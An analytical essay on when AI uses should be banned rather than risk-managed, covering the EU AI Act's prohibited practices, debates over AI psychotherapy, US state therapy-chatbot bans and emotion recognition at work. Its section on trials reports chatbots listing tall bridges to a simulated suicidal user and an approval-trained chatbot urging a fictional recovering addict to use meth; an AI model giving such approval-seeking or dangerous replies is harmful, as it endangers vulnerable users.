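# When an AI use should be banned outright instead of risk-managed

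## Managing a risk and banning a use

An outright ban on a use of artificial intelligence (AI) forbids it altogether, whereas most regulation would allow it on conditions. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the first attempt at a comprehensive law on the technology, prohibits ten practices, including social scoring and inferring employees' emotions. It permits a much larger group of systems, in fields such as hiring, policing and medicine, as long as the companies behind them keep the risks down. Outside the Act, lawmakers and campaigners have sought bans on AI psychotherapy, weapons that pick their own targets and the building of superintelligent systems. A ban needs more justification than ordinary regulation because it prevents any good the use might have done.

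The ordinary method is *risk management*, which allows a use only if someone identifies its risks, reduces them and judges what is left acceptable. At the other extreme, a *categorical ban* prohibits a use regardless of its benefits, any safeguards, or the consent of the people affected. Few actual bans are fully categorical, and much of the dispute over any one of them is about how close it comes to being categorical and why it should.

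### How the AI Act manages risk

The Act sorts AI systems by risk, which it defines as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) lists four tiers: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal or no risk. The Act prohibits the practices in the top tier and imposes no duties on systems in the bottom one. The transparency tier includes chatbots, whose users must be told that they are dealing with a machine.

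Risk management in the strict sense applies to the high-risk tier. A system can fall into this tier because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas that include employment, education, law enforcement and border control. Many of the duties fall on the *provider*, the company or public body that develops the system and puts it on the market, and others fall on the *deployer*, who uses it.

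Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications. Article 9 of the Act, which the European Commission's *Article 9* page reproduces as amended in July 2026, requires the company to run a risk management process throughout the product's life. The company first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when employers use the software as intended. One obvious risk is that the software marks down women who took career breaks. The company then evaluates the risks of normal use and of foreseeable misuse, such as an employer rejecting everyone below a cut-off without opening their applications. Once the product is on sale, the company adds what it learns from monitoring to this evaluation.

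The company must first change the design to eliminate or reduce each risk it has found, as far as is technically feasible, perhaps by retraining the model. It adds controls for risks that design cannot remove. It also gives employers information and, where appropriate, training. Before the sale, it tests the software against metrics and probability thresholds it has set in advance.

Some risk will usually remain. The retrained model, for example, may still rank some women a little too low. Article 9 of the Act allows this *residual risk* if, for each hazard and for the system as a whole, it "is judged to be acceptable". The Article doesn't specify a threshold or who judges this, so in practice the provider makes the first judgment. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* interprets the phrase through a principle from safety engineering, "as low as reasonably practicable",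 under which a provider keeps reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, find no method for calculating risk in either the Act's impact assessment or the Commission's later guidelines. They warn of "risk hacking" if providers may choose the method, since a provider has every reason to prefer one that puts its system in a lower tier.

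Article 9 also covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce, and this limit matters more for the question of bans. The process starts from the assumption that the use itself is acceptable. An objection that a machine should not rank people for jobs at all, however accurately, is not about a risk in this sense, because no redesign would meet the objection.

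None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 law amending the Act, postponed them. According to a guide on an independent reference site, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the duties for Annex III uses are delayed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

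### The ten prohibited practices

The bans are in Article 5 and already apply. Recital 28, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles and guide their interpretation, gives the rationale. According to the text on the European Commission's *Recital 28* page, AI can provide "novel and powerful tools for manipulative, exploitative and social control practices". The recital calls for prohibiting these practices because they contradict the Union's values of respect for human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law. They also contradict rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including non-discrimination, data protection, privacy and the rights of the child. The recital describes the practices as harmful and abusive but does not use the word "risk".

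The original eight bans date from 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. The Digital Omnibus added two more, which took effect on 2 December 2026, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) records. The table follows the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

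| Point in Article 5(1) | Practice | Applies since |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Harmful manipulation or deception | 2 February 2025 |
| (b) | Harmful exploitation of age, disability or hardship | 2 February 2025 |
| (ba) | Realistic sexual images or audio of identifiable people without their consent | 2 December 2026 |
| (bb) | Child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| (c) | Social scoring that leads to unjustified or out-of-context treatment | 2 February 2025 |
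| (d) | Predicting a person's crimes solely from a profile or personality traits | 2 February 2025 |
| (e) | Untargeted scraping of faces for recognition databases | 2 February 2025 |
| (f) | Inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| (g) | Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, politics, religion or sexuality | 2 February 2025 |
| (h) | Live remote biometric identification in public by police | 2 February 2025 |

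The rules on enforcement followed on 2 August 2026. A breach can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, the Act's highest penalty tier, according to *Chapter II*, a page on the same reference site as the guide to the delays. Some bans have conditions or exceptions. The ban on sexual images depends on consent, employers may infer emotions for medical or safety reasons, and police may use live identification for certain listed purposes once a court or an independent authority has approved it. *Chapter II* therefore goes too far in saying that no assessment, documentation or consent can make a banned practice lawful. The Act also exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The Bundesnetzagentur explains that most systems allowed under an exception to a ban are classed as high-risk, so the duties of Article 9 will apply to them.

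### Three tests, and the difference between ground and form

Bans differ in how firm they are, and three tests show how: whether a ban would yield to large benefits, to good safeguards, or to the consent of the people affected. The international prohibition of torture yields to none of these. The United Nations convention against torture allows no exceptions, whatever the circumstances, and neither a doctor's presence nor a signed consent form would make an interrogation under torture lawful. Trespass law is at the other extreme, since a visitor needs only the owner's permission. A prohibition on storing explosives falls in between, because a licence and a proper store will lift it but a neighbour's consent will not. The tests are a way to compare bans and are not part of the AI Act or any other statute.

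A ban's *ground* is the reason for it, and its *form* is how the legislator wrote the rule. A rule written without exceptions can still have a ground that allows them.

Staff at a hypothetical hospital want to paste patient notes into an outside chatbot. Of every 1,000 requests, 900 are harmless, and each of those saves €50 worth of working time. The other 100 would expose a patient's secrets, at a cost of €5,000 each. A reviewer who checked every request would pass all the harmless ones but catch only 80 of the harmful ones. With review, the hospital would gain €45,000 (900 × €50) and lose €100,000 (20 × €5,000), so it forbids the practice without exception. The rule is as strict on paper as the ban on torture, but it rests on this calculation. If a better reviewer caught 95 of the 100, the loss would drop to €25,000, less than the gain, and the hospital would no longer have this reason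 for the ban.

The three tests can therefore give different answers for a rule's text and for the reason behind it. The hospital's rule allows no exceptions as written, but a safeguard, the better reviewer, would remove the reason for it. The same distinction applies when someone defends fixed rules by pointing to the errors people make when they judge case by case. That may be a very good defence, but it rests on costs and benefits.

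Conversely, a rule that allows something under a condition can protect an interest that no benefit to others would outweigh. Surgeons may lawfully operate on a competent adult only if the patient has agreed. This rule protects the patient's say over their own body and does not rest on weighing benefits against harms.

The EU justifies its bans on both kinds of ground. Recital 28 appeals to values that the practices contradict. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's amending law also invoke dignity for the two newest bans, but then defend them in the language of weighing, as "closely tailored" and proportionate interferences with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business.

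Gasiola and colleagues explain the bans entirely as the result of weighing. They describe Article 5 as "risk avoidance", one strategy of risk management alongside "risk reduction" for the high-risk tier and "risk acceptance" for the lowest. Their main evidence is the exceptions. The law forbids emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety purposes, so they argue that the legislator must have balanced the intrusion against the purpose and found some purposes important enough to justify it. This explains the exceptions well but recital 28 rather badly. An exception also doesn't prove that the legislator balanced anything, since it may only mark off cases to which the reason for the ban never applied.

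### The case for managing risk

Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, makes a full case for risk management in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper supported by CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies. He borrows a list of four aims that a risk regulator might have: to eliminate risk entirely, to reduce it to an acceptable level, to reduce it until the costs become unbearable, or to balance the reduction against its costs. He holds that the AI Act pursues the last of these. An outright ban resembles the first aim, applied to a single use.

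Part of the case for managing a risk instead of banning a use is proportionality, which is sensible and, in the EU, legally required. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a prohibition of an economic activity is lawful only if it is appropriate and necessary for its aim. If several measures would achieve the aim, the legislator must choose the least onerous, and the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. A ban is therefore unlawful if less onerous safeguards would achieve the same thing. Risk management is in this sense the default, and a court reviewing a ban must weigh its disadvantages against its aim even if the ban's text allows no weighing.

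Ebers observes that people take risks to gain something, so a regulator who counts only harms will overlook the benefits lost when a useful system goes unused. His example is medical software. Some opaque systems, whose workings nobody can fully explain, are considerably more accurate than transparent ones. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer show that the accuracy outweighs the opacity. A ban on opaque systems would spare patients the risks of opacity but expose them to more wrong diagnoses.

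Risk management also makes it easier for regulators to correct their mistakes. Nobody can reliably estimate the risks and benefits of a new technology before it is in use, so regulators do better to watch how systems perform and adjust the rules. A ban makes this harder because a forbidden use produces little of the evidence that could show the ban was a mistake. The AI Act also makes bans harder to change. The Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses by itself, through delegated acts, but changing the bans in Article 5 takes new legislation.

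Ebers argues that, by this standard, important parts of the Act are not truly risk-based. He finds that the Act does not weigh benefits independently, and treats them only as one factor among several when the Commission revises the high-risk list. He finds little evidence behind the tiers, and quotes the Commission's admission in its impact assessment that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. The tiers are also closed lists, so a modest tool for finding duplicate records can be classed as high-risk because of the sector it is used in, unless its provider shows otherwise. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has high-impact capabilities, and therefore "systemic risk", although smaller models can be just as risky. Ebers also objects that the Act has no criterion for when a risk becomes unacceptable. It only lists banned practices,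 some of which Parliament and the member states' governments added with little or no justification. He concludes that the categories are a political compromise and "largely arbitrary".

The complaint about the missing criterion is strong, because without a criterion nobody can say whether an eleventh practice belongs on the list or whether one of the ten should come off. The complaint about evidence has less force against some bans than others. Defenders of a ban owe injury figures if their reason for it is that the practice often injures people. But a shortage of those figures does not count against a ban on a practice that wrongs people even when it works as planned, if that wrong is the reason for the ban.

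### Whether the harm may be traded at all

The general reply to the case for risk management is that it makes sense only for harms that may be traded for benefits. To judge a residual risk acceptable is to decide that the good the system does justifies the harm still to come. Many harms may be traded in this way. Every country with roads, for example, accepts some deaths for the sake of travel and tries to reduce them. With other harms, the objection is to the trade itself. Suppose a city could prove that ranking its residents by their behaviour cut petty crime by a tenth, with very few errors. Someone who thinks a government has no business ranking its residents could accept all of the city's figures and still object.

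Ebers makes much of this reply himself, in a part of his paper that fits awkwardly with the rest. He calls the Act's method "generally ill-suited" to fundamental rights because it neglects their non-negotiable character. Risk is a matter of degree, but an act either violates a right or does not. Risk analysis also adds up harms across a society, so an acceptable average can hide an immense harm to one person. If this is correct, his demand that regulators weigh benefits cannot apply to everything the Act protects. He concedes this when he asks whether harms that are hard to measure might call for a rights-based technique instead.

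But the reply has a legal weakness. Whether an act *violates* a right may be a yes-or-no question, but for most rights a court answers it by asking whether the interference was proportionate. European law routinely limits privacy and data protection, both named in recital 28, for good enough reasons. Only a few rights, such as the right not to suffer torture, allow no justified interference. Naming a right is therefore not enough to exempt a use from that weighing. There is also a philosophical doubt, because a person who believes that any harm can be outweighed by a large enough benefit will take "non-negotiable" to mean "very hard to outweigh". The reply establishes that a ban *could* be justified without any claim about the size of a risk, but each ban still needs its own argument that the use does harm of that kind.

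### How a use gets onto the list

*Article 112* of the Act requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether the list of prohibited practices needs amendment, and to send its findings to the Parliament and the Council. The Commission published its first report in May 2026. The Act gives no criteria for adding a ban, so the Commission inferred two from the law's purpose. To be added, a practice must undermine EU values or Charter rights in a way that Article 5 does not cover, and other EU legislation must not cover it either.

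The Commission consulted the member states, most of which saw no need for change. It also held a public consultation that drew 547 responses, and slightly more than a tenth of respondents proposed further bans. Finally, it reviewed 3,791 incidents that the OECD's monitor had collected from the start of 2024 to May 2025. About 30% of these warranted closer review, and roughly two thirds of that group were covered by Article 5 or close enough to it to raise the question of a new ban. The only clear gap was the lack of a ban on systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Digital Omnibus closed that gap two months later.

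Several respondents also wanted a ban on emotion recognition in migration control, which the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission saw no immediate need for one, citing a lack of empirical evidence that the high-risk rules fail to protect people's rights. But those rules had not begun to apply, so no such evidence could have existed, and since the postponement they will not apply before December 2027. This approach puts the burden of proof on those who want a ban and makes them wait until risk management has been tried and has failed. That is reasonable if they object that the practice is dangerous, but it does not address the objection that the practice is wrong however well it is managed.

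The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention requires each party to assess the need for a ban, a moratorium (a ban that ends on a set date or when stated conditions are met) or other measures for uses of AI that the party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This duty applies even if nobody has shown that safeguards have failed. However, the convention does not require a party to ban these uses, and each party decides for itself which uses are incompatible, so a party that finds none has nothing further to assess.

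## AI psychotherapy and the claim that some tasks belong to people

In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that people should never hand certain tasks to computers, such as the decisions of judges and psychiatrists, even if computers might do them well. Ten years earlier he had published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's typed statements into questions. It understood nothing, but people confided in it, and some psychiatrists hoped to treat patients with similar programs. Chatbots can now talk fluently with a depressed person for hours, and several US states forbid companies from offering this as therapy. If Weizenbaum's argument is right, it would justify such a ban even for a chatbot that treated patients effectively.

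### Weizenbaum's objection to a machine that cures

In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum grants that computers can make psychiatric judgments and may sometimes reach correct ones. "The point is that they ought not be given such tasks", he wrote, in a passage that the philosopher James Moor quotes in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). His reason was that a computer would always decide on a basis that no human being should accept. He set no upper limit on machine intelligence, but he thought it would stay alien to some human concerns however great it became, because a computer learns about the world differently from a human being.

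John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed Weizenbaum's book harshly. Both men agreed that psychotherapy is sometimes worth doing. Weizenbaum reports in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976) that McCarthy could not see what objection remained to a computer doing it if the computer cured people. The paper also contains Weizenbaum's answer.

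Weizenbaum answered with the example of surgeons, who have to keep a psychological distance from patients in order to cut into living flesh. After years of this, he wrote, many surgeons come to see their patients as nothing more than objects, and eventually see everyone that way, including themselves. He thought it would be worse still for patients to see themselves this way, and that nobody should ever force or even encourage them to. He feared that therapy by computer "necessarily induces just this kind of self-image". A patient who finished treatment with fewer symptoms but this self-image would not be fully cured. Weizenbaum compared the result to prefrontal lobotomy, brain surgery that also "cured" certain disorders but harmed the patient. He believed that machine therapy would also do society far too much harm by spreading this picture of human beings.

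The argument's moral premise, that nobody should lead a patient to regard himself as a mere object, is plausible and close to the idea of human dignity. Its factual premise, that computer therapy must have this effect, is much weaker. Weizenbaum presents it as a fear and offers no evidence. The comparison with surgeons concerns how practitioners come to see their patients, not how patients come to see themselves. A patient can also feel like an object in a rushed appointment with a human doctor. The case for a ban depends on the word "necessarily", because if computer therapy only sometimes had this effect, a better design might avoid it.

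The comparison with lobotomy supports McCarthy's position as much as Weizenbaum's. Relatives and doctors could see that lobotomy left many patients apathetic and dependent. If chatbot therapy did comparable harm, researchers could look for it in how patients describe themselves and how they live afterwards. Weizenbaum's claim about culture is harder to test or dismiss. It concerns people who never use the machine, so one patient's recovery does not refute it. But Weizenbaum presents the effect on culture as a harm, and a large enough benefit could in principle outweigh it.

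### Moor's answer

Moor, who taught at Dartmouth College, held that how well a computer makes a given kind of decision is an empirical question. Where the standard of success is clear, as in betting on horses, an assessor can check the computer's record. Where the standard is fuzzy, as in psychiatry, the assessor has to examine the computer's reasons. His example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain each recommendation. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable. Moor thought a computer might one day support its psychiatric judgments with instructive clinical observations, or even with a better theory of mental illness, and that nobody could rule this out in advance. In Moor's view, Weizenbaum confused a lack of information with a lack of competence when he argued that computers are outsiders to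 human life, since a well-informed outsider can decide very well.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that computers must be incompetent, but Weizenbaum had already conceded that they might decide correctly. People sometimes object to where something came from even when they have no complaint about its quality. A widow may think less of a moving letter of condolence when she learns that software wrote it. Psychotherapy is partly like the letter, if part of what a patient wants is to be understood by another person. It is also partly like an antibiotic, because the patient wants to be rid of an illness. Moor's reply addresses only the illness. His test for fuzzy standards also works less well now. A modern chatbot can produce a fluent justification for bad advice, so what happens to its patients is better evidence than the reasons it gives.

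Moor accepted that competence is not everything, and he considered three maxims that might keep computers out of some decisions even if they were competent. He rejected each with a counterexample:

- *Computers should never make decisions that people want to make.* If a computer's diagnoses saved many more lives than doctors' own, the lives would matter more than the doctors' wish to decide.
- *Computers should never make decisions that people make better.* Some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth a loss of quality.
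- *Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override.* If computers drove cars far more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever people took over, there would be a strong case for removing the override.

He concluded that people should judge each use of a computer by its consequences, in light of their basic goals and values. The only decisions he would bar computers from making entirely are what those goals and values should be and which come first. No further standard exists for checking a computer's choice of them.

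All three counterexamples imagine a benefit large enough to outweigh the maxim. They succeed against someone who defends the maxim as a way of getting good results, but they don't refute someone who holds that a task belongs to people whatever the benefit. That person must then accept avoidable deaths in the medical example, which is a lot to accept. Moor's one exception may also reach further into therapy than he noticed. Patients ask therapists whether to leave a marriage or give up a career, and these are questions about which of their values should come first. A chatbot can help someone think through such a question without deciding it, but one that steers a lonely user for months comes close to deciding it for them.

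Moor tied the danger of dehumanisation to responsibility. He argued that because nobody can sue a computer, people have to keep asking how it has shown its competence and why it is better than a human for the job. Economic pressure discourages them from asking. His position amounts to risk management with a demanding standard of proof.

### What Illinois forbids

Illinois has gone further. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* passed 105 to 0 in the House and 56 to 0 in the Senate and took effect on 1 August 2025, according to the state's official history of the bill, *Therapy Resources Oversight* (2025). No one may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it, and this rule expressly covers AI on the internet. The Act defines therapy as any service to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health.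 The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, depending on the degree of harm and the circumstances.

The Act also bars licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. "Therapeutic communication" is a broad term that includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. AI may also do support work, such as scheduling, billing, keeping therapy notes and finding referrals, if the therapist takes full responsibility for it. A therapist who records or transcribes sessions and uses AI for work such as note-taking must first notify the client in writing and get the client's consent.

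The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not purport to be therapy. One commentary, *An Illinois AI therapy ban*, concludes from these exemptions that chatbots for spiritual support remain legal. That goes too far, because the first two exemptions cover only services provided by people. The Act defines religious counselling as counselling by clergy and other religious leaders, and peer support as a service from people with "lived experience" of mental illness or addiction. A chatbot for spiritual support could still escape the ban if it counts as self-help or does not offer therapy, but the commentary rightly finds the line between therapy and self-help very unclear. The Act does not penalise people who confide in a general-purpose chatbot, as Popular Science's *Illinois' ban on AI therapy won't stop people from asking chatbots* points out.

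### Whose purpose the Illinois law serves

The Act's stated purpose is to ensure that qualified people deliver therapy and to protect consumers from "unlicensed or unqualified providers, including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". On this account, a chatbot is an unqualified provider, like a person who sets up as a psychologist without training. The bill's sponsor, Bob Morgan, described its target to Marketplace as "an AI bot pretending to be a therapist" (*New Illinois law restricts use of AI in psychotherapy*, 2025). The head of the state's licensing department objected to programs whose responses harm patients. None of these reasons concerns how machine therapy affects a patient's self-image.

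The rule is stricter than its purpose requires. Consumer protection law normally gives a product some way to qualify. A regulator forbids the sale of an untested drug but approves it once trials show that it works. Illinois has no such procedure for a chatbot, because only an individual can hold a licence. Even a psychologist who read every message, with the client's full agreement, could not let a well-tested system talk to that client about their distress. Weizenbaum would have wanted the same rule for clinics, but for different reasons from those in the Act.

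The exemptions are mixed evidence on whether the Act aims to prevent unqualified help or to ensure that comfort comes from a human being. It exempts clergy and fellow sufferers, who may have no training at all, which fits the second aim better. But that aim would not explain the exemption for self-help software. A simpler explanation is that the legislators wanted to leave existing human support alone, and the Act does mention respect for individual choice and for faith-based support.

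The legal basis of these laws may also hide some of the motives behind them. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) notes that state bans on AI therapy rely largely on the power to license mental health professionals. A legislator with Weizenbaum's reasons would therefore still write about qualifications. Marc Herstand of the National Association of Social Workers was more open, telling Missouri legislators that "healing happens within human relationships", according to *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*. He then said that AI cannot assess risk or interpret non-verbal cues. His remark about relationships is an objection in principle, but the one about non-verbal cues would no longer apply if the technology improved. His association, which played a key role in advancing the Illinois bill, also has an interest in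 the outcome because its members do the work that such laws reserve for people.

### The states that followed

Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) lists seven states that had banned them by November 2026. The laws differ more than the word "ban" suggests. The table draws on Becker's Behavioral Health and on Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026), a statute survey published on an app company's website.

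| State | Enacted | Main rule on AI therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 2025 | No AI presented as a therapist or doctor, or specifically programmed to provide professional mental health care |
| Illinois | August 2025 | No therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it; no therapeutic conversation between AI and clients |
| Tennessee | April 2026 | No AI advertised or represented as a qualified mental health professional |
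| Maine | April 2026 | No therapy by AI without a licensed professional |
| Colorado | June 2026 | No therapeutic conversation with AI unless a professional takes part in real time |
| Vermont | June 2026 | No independent delivery of mental health services by AI |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 | No therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it; no independent therapeutic decisions by AI |

Tennessee's law restricts only what companies claim. A similar rule in Missouri bars advertising AI as able to provide therapy or a mental health diagnosis, according to ungovr's *Missouri* (2026). The governor signed it in July, but the count of seven does not include Missouri. A ban on false claims protects people from deception, and a company can comply by labeling its product honestly.

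Utah allows mental health chatbots and regulates them through disclosure rules and safety duties. A chatbot must disclose that it is not human, and its supplier may not sell what users tell the chatbot. The supplier gains a legal defence if it documents how it developed the system and adopts a safety policy. According to Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health*, the policy must show that a licensed therapist helped develop and review the system, and that users' safety takes priority over keeping them engaged.

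California's legislature passed a ban, SB 903, and LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records only one vote against it in the final roll calls. The bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, said in a statement from his office that AI could be a tool for professionals but "cannot be the professional itself". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026, without defending therapy by machine. He found its restrictions disproportionately broad, including a requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening results, and invited further work on protecting professional judgment, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

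The EU AI Act does not ban AI therapy as such, but its ban on exploiting vulnerable people could apply to an abusive chatbot.

### What the trials and the failures show

The consumer-protection case for a ban depends on whether chatbots help or harm patients. The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth researchers had trained on therapy dialogues written for the purpose. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues reported the results in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (*NEJM AI*, 2025). They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list.

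Depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list, on a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27. The 3.5-point difference is a large effect by the usual conventions, and it was still present four weeks after the treatment period. Anxiety and eating concerns also improved more with Therabot. Participants rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

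The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so it shows that Therabot was better than no treatment but not that it was as good as a therapist. People on a waiting list also often do worse than they would with a convincing placebo. The participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms. The trial also tested the chatbot under human supervision. Staff watched the conversations and stepped in 15 times over a participant's safety and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice.

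*The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (Spytska, 2025) reports a trial of 104 women with anxiety disorders in areas of active fighting in Ukraine. One group used a chatbot called Friend every day, and the other saw a psychologist three times a week. Anxiety fell by 30% to 35% with the chatbot and by 45% to 50% with the psychologist, depending on the scale. The psychologist group improved more, but few health systems could offer anyone three sessions a week.

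These results weaken the claim that no chatbot can provide useful treatment, and the case for any ban based on it. They are less relevant to Weizenbaum's claim. Patients' ratings of their bond with Therabot are some evidence against his prediction that patients would feel like objects, since people rarely report a warm bond with something that makes them feel that way. But neither trial measured how patients saw themselves, and a critic could say that a warm bond with a machine is the confusion he feared.

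The evidence of harm comes mostly from tests with invented patients. Moore, a Stanford researcher, and colleagues gave chatbots prompts that simulated mental health problems. In one, the user had just lost their job and asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. Several chatbots listed bridges, the Daily Herald reported. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association called this the opposite of what therapists do, because a therapist's job includes challenging unhealthy thoughts. In another experiment, researchers trained a chatbot to win approval from simulated users, and it told a fictional recovering addict to take "a small hit of meth" to get through the week. The reply shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often products on the market give such advice.

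Real people have allegedly been harmed too. Popular Science reported that a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, over her son's suicide. The company agreed in January 2026 to settle the case. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

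All this is a strong case for regulation and a weaker one for the bans the states have passed. The tests found defects in particular systems, most of them now well over a year old, and developers can correct such defects. A ban on offering therapy largely misses the companion and general-purpose chatbots involved in the alleged deaths and injuries, but it does cover purpose-built systems like Therabot. Nearly half of the people who could benefit from therapy have no access to it, according to Popular Science, and Padilla's own office says in *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots* that almost a third of Californians live where there are too few providers. Some of these people will turn to a general chatbot if the law keeps a tested one off the market.

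The laws in these states do not always make clear whether researchers may run further trials. The three Illinois exemptions do not include clinical research, although a trial with selected participants may not count as offering therapy "to the public". A May 2026 version of the Colorado bill, published before the governor signed the final act, expressly allowed research overseen by an ethics board.

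### Objections to performance and objections in principle

Better trial results should persuade people who oppose AI therapists only because they expect bad treatment. In *Performance or Principle*, Friis and Riley (2025) used a survey to separate this kind of objection from the kind that remains however good the technology becomes. They asked 2,357 US adults, matched to the census by demographic quotas, about 940 occupations, with each respondent rating ten. Respondents said whether AI should do each job with its present abilities, and whether it should if it outperformed people at lower cost.

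Respondents supported automating 30% of the occupations given AI's present abilities, and 58% if AI were better and cheaper. For most jobs, then, their resistance was largely about performance. But for 12% of occupations, including therapy, caregiving and spiritual leadership, they found automation morally repugnant even if AI were better and cheaper.

A defender of Weizenbaum can cite the survey as evidence that many people share his objection and that good trial results will probably not make it disappear. The survey also gives a legislature a democratic reason to act that does not depend on harm to patients. But a widely shared moral objection can be wrong. Many people once found life insurance repugnant because they saw it as a wager on death, and people now regard it as prudent. The survey question was also about handing over an occupation, which is a much bigger step than letting one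 patient choose a chatbot. A respondent could want to keep human therapists without wanting to stop a neighbour from using a chatbot. In a May 2024 YouGov survey, 55% of adults under 30 said they would be more comfortable telling their worries to a "confident AI chatbot" than to a person, according to Popular Science.

### Benefits, safeguards and consent

Under the Illinois law, offering a chatbot as therapy would be illegal even if it outperformed every therapist in the state. But the law's stated purpose is to protect consumers, which would not justify banning a treatment that works better than the human alternative. The ban is therefore categorical by this test, although its justification depends on how well chatbots work.

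The states disagree on safeguards. Illinois makes no exception for a supervised conversation between a client and an AI system, while Colorado allows one if the professional takes part in real time, according to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026). An earlier version of California's bill would have let therapists use products that the federal Food and Drug Administration had approved and that complied with health privacy law, as Reed Smith reported in *California lawmakers target AI mental health services with new bill*. That kind of exception fits the purpose of consumer protection much better than the Illinois rule does, because it would allow chatbots that pass a review. Weizenbaum could not accept it, because he objected to having a machine as therapist, which a regulator's approval would not change.

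Consent does not lift the ban on AI therapy in Illinois either, although clients can agree to AI note-taking. Licensing laws normally work this way. Patients cannot waive the requirement that their surgeon be qualified, partly because they are badly placed to judge this for themselves. That reason is weaker where an independent body has already tested the product and the patient knows what it is. Weizenbaum's claim about culture gives a different reason to disregard consent, because patients cannot agree on everyone else's behalf to a poorer idea of what a person is. But that harm, if it exists, would come just as much from private conversations with general-purpose chatbots, whether or not anyone calls them therapy, and the Illinois law does not restrict those conversations.

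## Emotion recognition at work and school, and protections that cannot be signed away

Emotion recognition software estimates what people feel from their faces, voices, movements or other bodily signals. Employers could use it to find out which staff are bored, resentful or about to leave, and schools to see which pupils have stopped paying attention. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta are among the companies interested in collecting such data about workers, according to The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026). The EU AI Act forbids almost all emotion recognition at work and school, even if the worker agrees. Illinois also disregards patients' consent to AI therapy, but does so to protect those patients. Lawmakers have a different reason to disregard a worker's consent to emotion monitoring, because it can harm colleagues who refuse.

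### What Article 5(1)(f) forbids

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the most detailed interpretation of the ban, but do not bind the courts. The Commission takes "workplace" to include shops, vehicles and video calls, and reads the ban as also protecting job applicants, trainees, volunteers, students of any age and candidates for admission. Elsewhere, the Act normally allows emotion recognition as a high-risk use.

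The Commission gives many examples, and some of them come in instructive pairs.

| Setting | Forbidden | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Call centre | Tracking employees' anger | Tracking customers' anger |
| Work in front of customers or cameras | Inferring from a missing smile that an employee is unhappy | Counting how often a newsreader smiles |
| Online exam | Inferring that a student is anxious | Following a student's eye movements to detect cheating |
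| Language app that reads emotions | A school requires students to use it | A learner uses it outside any school |
| Stress at work | Monitoring employees' general stress levels | Measuring stress that poses a specific danger, for example near dangerous machines |

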